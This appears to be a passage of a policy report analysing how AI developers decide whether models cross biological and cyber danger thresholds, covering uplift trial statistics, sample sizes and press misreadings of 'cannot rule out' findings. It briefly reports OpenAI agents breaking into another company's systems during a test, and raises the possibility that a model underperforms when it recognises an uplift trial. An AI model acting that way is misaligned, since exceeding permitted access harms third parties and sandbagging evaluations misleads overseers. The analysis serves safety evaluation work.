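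GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. It preferred a company that was open about its constraints to one that made commitments it would not keep, and it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem was really competition, since no company could solve it alone.

### CB-2 after the rewrite

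The new policy allows a rough test of the cost explanation. If the expense of ASL-4 had been keeping Anthropic from concluding that a model crossed the threshold for helping expert teams, it might have reached that conclusion once it removed the expense. Instead, it judged in April that Mythos Preview fell short of the new threshold, CB-2, and it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, lists poor judgement about how complex an experimental design should be among Mythos Preview's limitations.

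In May, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2, raising the required model ability and lowering the required weapon severity. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The current version requires the model to replace a rare specialist across the whole process, from design to deployment, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19.

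The definition may have affected the verdict on Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but wrote in the same passage that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the wording of the February threshold, although Anthropic did not specify how destructive the resulting weapons might be.

Anthropic also applied protections, and accepted the inconvenience to its customers, while reporting that the model had not reached CB-2. The public model, Fable 5, passed biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. CB-1 alone would have required some of this blocking, but *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes the protections as a response to both kinds of weapon.

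This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the trigger reading. If a finding meant only that Anthropic was taking an action, the company would have had no reason to take the action and withhold the finding. A positive verdict would have created few new obligations, because the company's plan for CB-2 added little to ASL-3 beyond wider coverage and advice to policymakers about specific threats. The verdict could still have been embarrassing, because Anthropic recommends much stronger security for any developer that reaches CB-2 but does not promise to provide that security itself. But embarrassment would have been far less serious than a pause that might last years.

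### An expensive open verdict

OpenAI's treatment of Astra, a model still in development, is a more direct counterexample. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and it paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of such concerns.

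In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If high costs always discouraged "cannot rule out" findings, we would expect OpenAI to have looked for a way to rule out the capability.

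Some of these costs came from a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterward to improve security. OpenAI would have faced much of the expense even if Astra had been worse at hacking, so the finding accounts for only part of the total.

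The evidence about Astra was also strong. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The formula covers this case, since a high enough probability justifies even very expensive safeguards.

Anthropic responded differently to growing doubt that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It had no plans to release that model but did not slow development more broadly.

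| Verdict | Cost of acting | What the developer reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Low, with safeguards ready | Could not rule it out | Applied ASL-3 |
| Opus 4.6, CBRN-4 (February 2026) | Very high, perhaps a long pause | Not crossed, with doubts | Kept ASL-3 |
| Opus 4.6, AI R&D-4 (February 2026) | Moderate | Not crossed, with doubts | Published a sabotage report anyway |
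| Mythos 5, CB-2 (June 2026) | Low after the rewrite | Not crossed, with doubts | Blocked most biology questions on Fable 5 |
| Astra, Critical cyber (August 2026) | High, though partly due to an earlier incident | Could not rule it out, later confirmed | Paused some work and delayed release |

The burden of acting on a verdict predicts the first two verdicts well, but not the other three. Anthropic reported that two thresholds had not been crossed when the burden of a positive verdict would have been manageable, and OpenAI left a verdict open when doing so imposed a heavy burden.

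### Other explanations for the pattern

The wording of the thresholds explains some of the verdicts. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that a threshold defined by a complete process favours negative verdicts. Assessors need evidence that a model can help all the way from design to deployment to show that it has crossed CB-2, but they can show that it has not by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. The novice threshold requires only significant help, so a single weakness in the model is less decisive. This difference would produce an open verdict on Opus 4 and negative ones on CB-2 even if safeguards were free.

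The post proposes intermediate warning levels linked to measurable results, such as how long trial participants take to finish a task or how often a human has to correct the model. Developers would set these levels in advance, and partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger protections. The Opus 4 trial shows a limit to this idea, because Anthropic declined to clear the model even though it scored below the company's preset mark.

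Some capabilities are also much easier to demonstrate than others. OpenAI could let Astra attack real software in a controlled setting, and the company settled its open verdict on the model in 25 days. Nobody can ethically ask a novice to make and release a biological weapon, so the doubt about Opus 4 lasted far longer.

The age of the tests may also matter. If assessors have no test that could show a model crossing the threshold, they may keep reporting that it has not, regardless of the consequences of a positive verdict. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since the one Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8 in May. They encouraged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more studies with human participants and commission independent assessments.

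Five verdicts from two companies are too few to separate these explanations, especially as the evidence, the costs and the definitions all changed at once. A developer could test whether cost influences the verdict by giving two groups of assessors the same results and telling only one group what safeguards a positive verdict would require. If the informed group cleared the model more often than the other group when the safeguards were expensive, cost would be affecting the finding itself as well as the decision based on it.

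## Whether the uplift trials could have ruled the capability out

The three readings differ on how much a "cannot rule out" finding depends on test results. If the finding is a claim about probability, a developer should drop it after a sufficiently reassuring result. If it mainly reflects a burden of proof or a decision to take precautions, a developer might publish it whatever the tests showed. The uplift trials offer a way to check which reading fits, because their size and design determine which results could have excluded the capability.

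### The planning trial of Opus 4

The finding on Opus 4 rested partly on the weapons-planning trial, which had eight to ten people in each group. The group without a model averaged 25%. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53, and the group with the smaller Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70. Under the same grading rubric, the older Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53.

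Under the cut-offs Anthropic had set, an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of at least 5, or a gain of at least 0.8 in the raw score, would create significant additional risk. It thought written plans were a much weaker guide to real attacks than its threat analysis called for, but used similar cut-offs anyway to be conservative.

Opus 4's result was below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic judged that it could not rule out the capability because the result was "sufficiently close". This was reasonable, because averages from such small groups are imprecise. Anthropic gave the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% but did not say what "±" meant. If it was the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores) and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about 1.8 to 4.1. The trial would then have shown that Opus 4 improved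 written plans, but it would not have excluded an uplift well above 2.8.

The same calculation for Sonnet 4, which scored 42% ± 11%, gives an interval of about 1.2 to 2.7, which ends just below the cut-off. So even a trial this small could rule the capability out, and on this assumption it did for Sonnet 4. Opus 4's group would have had to average about 43% for the same result. Anthropic's different verdicts on the two models are therefore consistent with what the trial could exclude, although the version of Sonnet 4 tested was an earlier one, probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

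This agreement depends on what "±" meant. If it marked a 95% confidence interval for each average, the uplift could have been as high as 5.4 for Opus 4 and 3.6 for Sonnet 4, and the trial could not rule the capability out for either model. If it marked a standard error, the internet-only average was so uncertain that the interval for Opus 4's uplift had no upper limit.

More participants would have helped, but Anthropic would have needed roughly 200 in each group for an 80% chance of excluding an uplift of 2.8, if the true uplift was 2.53 and individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points.

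Epoch AI pointed out that the upper cut-off, five times the internet-only score of 25%, is 125%. The alternative cut-off, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no result could have reached either figure, so the trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left the question open, but could not have shown that the model was over the upper cut-off. Epoch AI allowed that the cut-off might make sense if the scale went beyond 100%, but Anthropic had not specified whether it did.

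An average score also gives credit for plans that would fail. Every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude, so nobody produced a plan that would have worked as written. But when none of nine people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What the scores leave out

In June 2025, Epoch AI made a broader criticism that outsiders could not tell what many of these evaluations measured. Anthropic, for example, had not published the rubric for its planning trial. Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy might keep useful information from attackers, but noted that developers also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. It suspected that incentives played a part, since a company that tests its own model has a reason to test lightly and avoid extra safety work.

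Epoch AI reviewed eight AI companies and found that the amount of testing varied widely. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any. Companies rarely ran their private tests on each other's models, so nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, even though the two companies' models had similar general capabilities.

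The public question sets were easier to inspect but also had weaknesses. In one part of LAB-Bench, a collection of questions about laboratory research, a model has to find errors that the question writers inserted into published protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol instead. Epoch AI had more confidence in SecureBio's virology questions because they focus on practical problems whose answers are hard to find online.

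None of this tested manual skill, and very little of it tested whether someone could get access to a suitable laboratory. People who doubt that chatbots could help make biological weapons often cite these two obstacles as their main reasons. Epoch AI thought these skeptics might be exaggerating the importance of manual skill, since virologists did not generally rank it above the other obstacles, but it concluded that answering their doubts would probably take physical trials.

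### Novices working on a computer

A larger study of the same generation of models found substantial uplift, but on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and spent two months answering hard biology questions, alternating between using AI models and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically completed one longer computing task, either with the models or without them. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

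The models made novices about three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues described the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They labelled the interval as an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the two success rates. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to a gain of between 7 and 22 percentage points.

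With a ten-point margin, this study shows uplift and cannot rule out uplift above the margin. It could have produced a reassuring result, because if the models did not help novices answer questions on a screen, they would probably not help them much in a laboratory. Instead, novices with models scored 27.7% on the virology questions, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI.

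On one task, a long exercise in virology design, novices with models scored lower than those without (53.4% versus 58.2%), though Zhang and colleagues considered the scores statistically similar. They had given every participant the published paper describing the underlying method, and suspected that this removed much of the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the information. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, which complicates the comparison, but the result suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding and explaining existing information.

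### The first laboratory pilots

The earliest laboratory trials were too small to support any conclusion. Anthropic ran one in 2024 in which eight people attempted some basic laboratory protocols. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, so a model had little room to raise success rates.

A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a procedure that took about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT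 group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in two samples from the internet group and three from the ChatGPT group.

That last difference, 20 percentage points, has a 95% confidence interval of about -32 to +60. If only one of the five people using ChatGPT had succeeded, compared with three in the internet group, the interval would still have reached +16 points, so even that result could not have shown that ChatGPT was harmless. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups.

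Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests because people vary too much. They argued that researchers would learn more by recording in detail where an AI model helps or misleads. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Developers could use observations like this to learn how a model helps and where to place safeguards.

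Their argument assumes that nobody needs a single yes or no from such a study, but AI developers do, because they have to decide whether a model is below a threshold. Detailed observations can inform that decision, but they don't give the upper limit on uplift that a developer needs to rule out a capability.

### The eight-week laboratory trial

In 2024 Righetti called for a trial in which novices spent months trying to make a relatively harmless virus. He later helped run a similar trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and had to work out for themselves which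 methods and materials to use.

The models included Opus 4, the subject of Anthropic's "cannot rule out" finding, and models from OpenAI and Google. All had their safety classifiers switched off. Participants could use several at once, so the trial measured the help from the leading models together, not from Opus 4 alone.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about -10 to +7 percentage points, which rules out an uplift of ten points but not one of five.

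The conclusion changes if the assessors state their margin as a ratio. Hong and colleagues reported that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore don't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances. Because so few people succeed without help, a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would fall below a ten-point margin, but it would still mean twice as many successful novices for the same number of attempts. Neither Anthropic's threshold nor OpenAI's specifies which kind of margin to use.

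The results on individual tasks are compatible with a larger uplift. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference of 13.5 percentage points with an interval of about -2 to +29. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the four tasks that the researchers divided into steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps.

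Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fits the evidence that AI helped people progress even when they did not finish.

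The low success rate made the main comparison less able to detect uplift. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The table compares each trial's main result with a margin. The intervals for the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trials are based on the assumption that "±" was a standard deviation and that each group had nine people.

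| Trial | Without and with AI | Uplift and 95% interval | Margin | Uplift shown? | Uplift above the margin ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4, written plans | Average score of 25% and 63% | 2.5 times (1.8 to 4.1) | 2.8 times | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4, written plans | Average score of 25% and 42% | 1.7 times (1.2 to 2.7) | 2.8 times | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | Accuracy of about 5% and 17% | +12 points (+7 to +22) | 10 points | Yes | No |
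| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory | 2 of 5 and 3 of 5 | +20 points (-32 to +60) | 10 points | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 5 of 76 and 4 of 77 | -1 point (-10 to +7) | 10 points | No | Yes |
| The same trial, as a ratio | 6.6% and 5.2% | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) | 2 times | No | No |

The two trials published since July 2026 do not settle the question either. Both used written plans. Amazon reported no confidence intervals, and Reflection AI's trial had no internet-only group.

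### How large a decisive trial would be

Suppose that 20% of novices complete a task without AI, that a model makes no difference, and that assessors want to rule out an uplift of ten percentage points. They accept a 5% chance of clearing a model that really has that much uplift, and they want an 80% chance of clearing a harmless one. The number of people in each group should then be

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 198

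The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The next part of the formula measures how much the two success rates vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the margin. The earlier figure of about 250 per group allowed only a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing a model.

Other assumptions would change the size considerably:

| Success without AI | True effect of the model | Uplift to rule out | People per group |
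|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 10 points | 198 |
| 20% | None | 5 points | 792 |
| 20% | +5 points | 10 points | 860 |
| 6.6% | None | 10 points | 76 |
| 6.6% | None | A doubling | Roughly 400 |

In the third row, the model helps by less than the margin. A trial with 198 people per group would usually fail to show this, even though the assessors consider that much help negligible. The last two rows use the success rate of the internet group in the eight-week trial. That trial happened to be about the right size to rule out a ten-point increase, but it was far too small to rule out a doubling.

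A trial with 400 people would not be especially expensive by AI companies' standards. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, put the cost of the eight-week trial at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 400 people would cost about $5 million, and probably less because much of the spending was fixed. He thought the main obstacle was finding capable people to run such trials, since the first one had needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

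Developers could afford trials large enough to reduce the statistical uncertainty, but those trials might still test the wrong task or end after the models had changed.

### Plans and stand-in tasks

Tests of written plans and tests of laboratory work can give different results for similar models. In mid-2025, AI helped Anthropic's participants write much better plans and helped Zhang and colleagues' participants answer far more questions, but it made no clear difference to how many people finished the core laboratory tasks. Having more people write plans would give a more precise estimate of how much AI helps with planning, but it would not show how much of that help carries over to laboratory work.

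*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* describes the difference as a gap between layers. Uplift in finding information is large, and tests can hardly measure further improvement. Uplift across a complete operation, however, is low and uncertain, and does not rise steadily from one model to the next. A verdict therefore depends heavily on which layer a developer tests.

Laboratory trials use stand-ins too. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people practise the steps separately, so completing every task would not have shown that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone. A trial could therefore overestimate the danger, as Epoch AI had warned. It could also underestimate the danger, because a determined attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks and try harder than a paid volunteer.

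A task can also be too easy or too hard to reveal uplift. In the two pilots, people did well without AI, and in the eight-week trial, almost nobody completed the core tasks with or without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted tasks that almost nobody could do without AI, but such a task reveals uplift only if a fair number of people can do it with AI. When both groups mostly fail, the final totals don't reveal whether AI gave no help or too little to finish the tasks.

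Even a large effect in a laboratory would need interpretation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the eight-week trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it shows that informed people do not expect uplift on a stand-in task to increase danger by the same factor.

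### Users who get less than the model can give

Many participants did not make full use of the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone beat novices using AI on most of the computer tasks that had scores for both. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Some participants apparently distrusted correct answers or asked the wrong questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped a model identify what was going wrong.

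Whether novices' poor use of the model makes the trials misleading depends on what the threshold covers. If it covers how much a typical novice gains from AI, a trial should not correct for poor use, because poor use limits that gain. But people become better at using AI, and other developers build tools that make it easier to use, so a novice in 2027 may get more from the same model than one did in 2025. This is one reason Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

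However, their data do not support a simple version of this objection. People who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. More practice might still have helped, but merely encouraging people to send more messages probably would not have.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model may also underperform if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial. This could explain why Opus 4.6 gave experts slightly less help than Opus 4.5 did, but chance variation between two small trials could equally explain it. A larger trial would reduce the chance variation but not the underperformance, because the model would underperform with every participant.

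### Results that arrive too late

The eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. According to Righetti's post for METR, companies released four frontier models during the trial. Participants could use two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only for the last part of the trial. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

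The generation of model tested seems to matter. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The 2025 models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and methods, while models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. Missing manual skill was therefore not the only reason that AI failed to help. The analysis tested advice and not laboratory performance, so it does not establish that newer models would produce uplift, but it does make the 2025 result a poor basis for concluding that they would not.

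RAND's own 2024 trial has also become outdated. According to Gupta and colleagues, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with an AI model and some without, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). The trial used models from the summer of 2023. Anthropic cited the result in September 2025 and argued that its own trial, with much better models, had superseded it.

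Reassuring trial results go out of date faster than worrying ones. If a trial shows that a model gives novices dangerous help, a more capable successor probably does too, but a successor may be dangerous even when a trial cleared the earlier model. A developer that relies on long trials therefore has to keep renewing its evidence that a threshold has not been crossed.

Righetti reported that the eight-week trial surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several of them revised their estimates of the current risk somewhat downwards. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. Both responses are reasonable, because the trial used models from the previous summer and Anthropic was by then deciding about stronger ones. For the same reason, Anthropic was unlikely to reverse its "provisional" decision on Opus 4 because of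 a trial of this length, since a better model would be in use before the results arrived.

METR published Righetti's proposal for dealing with the delay. Researchers would run large trials about twice a year and use the results to interpret scores on quicker tests, which developers would apply to each new model in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, developers could tighten the safeguards on a model they had already released. Righetti acknowledged that this works only if the release is reversible and the danger in the meantime is tolerable. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

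## How journalists, officials and sceptics have read the findings

Most people who hear about a "cannot rule out" finding hear about it from a journalist. In July 2025, five days after the system card for ChatGPT agent appeared, Semafor reported the finding in a short newsletter item, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, and that it was applying safeguards as a precaution. Semafor's headline left out that doubt, and its first sentence restored only part of it by saying the model "might raise" the risk.

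Semafor correctly reported that OpenAI was "treating" the model as High capability and taking precautions, and said this was because the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words come from a sentence in which OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and Semafor left that out. "Could potentially" is true, since a lack of definitive evidence leaves the possibility open, but a reader would probably assume that the tests had found a specific danger. The results were mixed, and OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up.

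The headline also presents a finding about capability as a risk of attack. OpenAI had assessed what a novice could gain from the model with its refusals removed, not how likely an attack was. But OpenAI had made this error easier by listing more frequent terrorist attacks beside High capability in its Preparedness Framework.

### Opus 4 in the press

Perrigo's report on Opus 4 for TIME was largely accurate. The headline described Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards, and the opening sentence used "might be capable". Perrigo quoted Kaplan's denial that Anthropic knew the model was risky, and added that the company could return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. Perrigo also said that the uplift trials had used a model without the new constraints.

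Pastor's article for the technology site Xataka On, *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, drew on the TIME interview. The full headline describes AI models creating biological weapons themselves, whereas Anthropic had tested whether a model could help a person to do so. A summary line adds that Opus 4 "posed several threats", which goes further than anything Anthropic had concluded about biology. But the body of the article quotes Kaplan's caveat almost in full, so a reader who got that far would have had a fairly accurate idea of the finding.

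Pastor also repeated Kaplan's statement that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at guiding inexperienced people. TIME had mentioned that Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trials, but Pastor left this out, so readers might conclude that the public version of Claude would give the same guidance to anyone who asked.

Four weeks after the release of Opus 4, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, that models in the ASL-3 category "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" and are powerful enough to pose significant risks. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without determining that the model met the threshold, so Nolan mistook a model treated as if it met the threshold for one that did. The terminology makes this mistake easy, because ASL-3 is a set of protections but "ASL-3 model" sounds like a measurement of the model.

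Nolan's article was mainly about OpenAI. Its headline stated that the company's future models "will have" a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development, but the text used "could". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had said the company was "expecting some of the successors" of o3 to reach the High level, so the headline only slightly exaggerated a fairly confident forecast. But anyone who read it in June and then saw Semafor's headline in July might have thought the forecast had already come true, when OpenAI had only begun to treat a model as High.

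### Reports from 2026

Some reports on Anthropic's 2026 findings kept the hedges, among them the news summary *Behold Mythos!* and Webull's summary of the August Risk Report.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an Axios article, covers Anthropic's recent disclosure of five potential cases, between December and August, of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances pathogens in a laboratory to study them. The headline presents the danger as a fact, but the article quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic thought they showed instead that state actors of concern were pursuing research with both peaceful and harmful uses,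 and were getting round its access controls.

Bettelheim and Owens reported this disclosure accurately, though it is easy to misread. The cases suggest that some people seek such help, which a capability test cannot show. But in at least two cases, the people were already researchers, so the cases reveal little about what a novice could do.

The same article mentions a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines experts who think AI already increases the risk with those who only expect it to. The experts may also have based their views partly on developers' warnings, so the survey is weak support for any claim about a particular model.

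Specialists outside the companies have read the findings with mixed accuracy. Epoch AI reported both parts of the Opus 4 finding, but the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 softened a categorical verdict to "unlikely".

A handful of articles can show that each of these errors occurs, but not how often. Nobody appears to have counted misreadings across a proper sample of the coverage, so the claim that journalists routinely misread the findings rests on examples, and some of those articles report the findings accurately.

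### Doubt mistaken for reassurance

Readers can make the opposite mistake of treating a lack of proof as evidence of safety. A sceptic could quote OpenAI's phrase "do not have definitive evidence" and omit the precautions, just as Semafor quoted the danger without the denial. Reflection AI made a similar error when it treated its 20-person trial as evidence that neither model materially helped novices.

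The title of *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* is a milder case. It assumes that the models gave no uplift, although the data from the eight-week trial did not rule out a doubling of a novice's chance of success.

Intelligence agencies have had similar trouble with officials. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran opened with the high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* describes the "firestorm" that followed. President Bush called the opening words "eye-popping", and they seemed to undercut both the argument for military action and his administration's campaign for sanctions.

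The analysts' claim was narrower. A footnote in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007) limits "nuclear weapons program" to weapons design and covert uranium work, which excludes the declared enrichment Iran was continuing. The sentence about the halt also includes a judgment that Iran was at least keeping its options open, and a full page of the estimate explains its terms. The public argument was still mostly about that sentence's first clause, which reported the halt.

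### Words and the numbers people hear

Misreadings of this kind are older than AI. In his essay for the CIA, Kent recalls a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the analysts had meant. Kent put them at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed considerably lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

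This was an anecdote about one small board, but later work supports it. Wark surveyed how intelligence readers understood such terms in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. They generally agreed on "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed considerably about others.

Kent concluded from the episode that analysts should use "possible" without any adjective, and only for important matters whose odds they could not estimate. The word would then alert officials to make contingency plans. He warned that it would lose this effect if analysts used it too often for minor matters. A developer that cannot estimate the chance of a dangerous capability, and applies safeguards anyway, is using "cannot rule out" much as Kent wanted analysts to use "possible". An official who learned the phrase from the 2007 estimate would understand it differently, because its glossary applies the phrase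 to remote events.

#### Direction

Probability phrases also draw attention either to an event happening or to its not happening. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen called this property directionality and studied it with Wibecke Brun. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, described an early demonstration with two oil forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A different group was told that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. The first forecaster got the credit because "possible" points towards the outcome, even though it seemed to convey a lower probability.

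Teigen and Brun later tested the direction of a phrase by asking people to complete a sentence. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, but give reasons against one when the sentence begins "It is not quite certain". Direction also affects decisions. People will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain".

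This may have affected even TIME's careful report. Perrigo wrote that Anthropic was "not entirely certain" that the model posed severe risks. His wording is close to the phrase from which most of Teigen's participants inferred the higher probability, which Teigen put at perhaps 70%. Kaplan had said only that the model was close enough to the threshold that Anthropic could not exclude the risk.

Nobody seems to have applied the completion test to "cannot rule out". People might finish "We cannot rule out that the model would help a novice, because" with the model's high scores, which would suggest that the phrase draws attention to danger. They might instead say that the tests were too weak, which is a statement about the evidence rather than the model. OpenAI's "we do not have definitive evidence" seems more likely to prompt reasons for doubting the danger, such as the mistakes that specialists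 found in the agent's advice. If so, the two companies' phrases may lead readers to opposite views of the danger, although both companies responded with safeguards.

Statements about what a model could do, such as Kaplan's remark that someone "could try to synthesize something like COVID", may instead convey the worst outcome while leaving its probability open. Teigen and his colleagues found that people who explain why an activity is risky rarely mention probability. They say what "can" happen, as in "you can fall and be killed". The researchers also showed people how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted. When asked how long a battery "can" last, people tended to choose extreme values that few batteries had reached.

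#### Climate reports and the pull towards the middle

The best measurements of how readers turn such words into numbers concern reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and defines its probability terms numerically. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois. Each read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some had no guidance, some could open the IPCC's definitions with one click, and others saw a range of numbers beside each term.

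| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate without numbers in the text | Median estimate with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, the typical reader assigned "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely", more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". Double negatives in some of the sentences may have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

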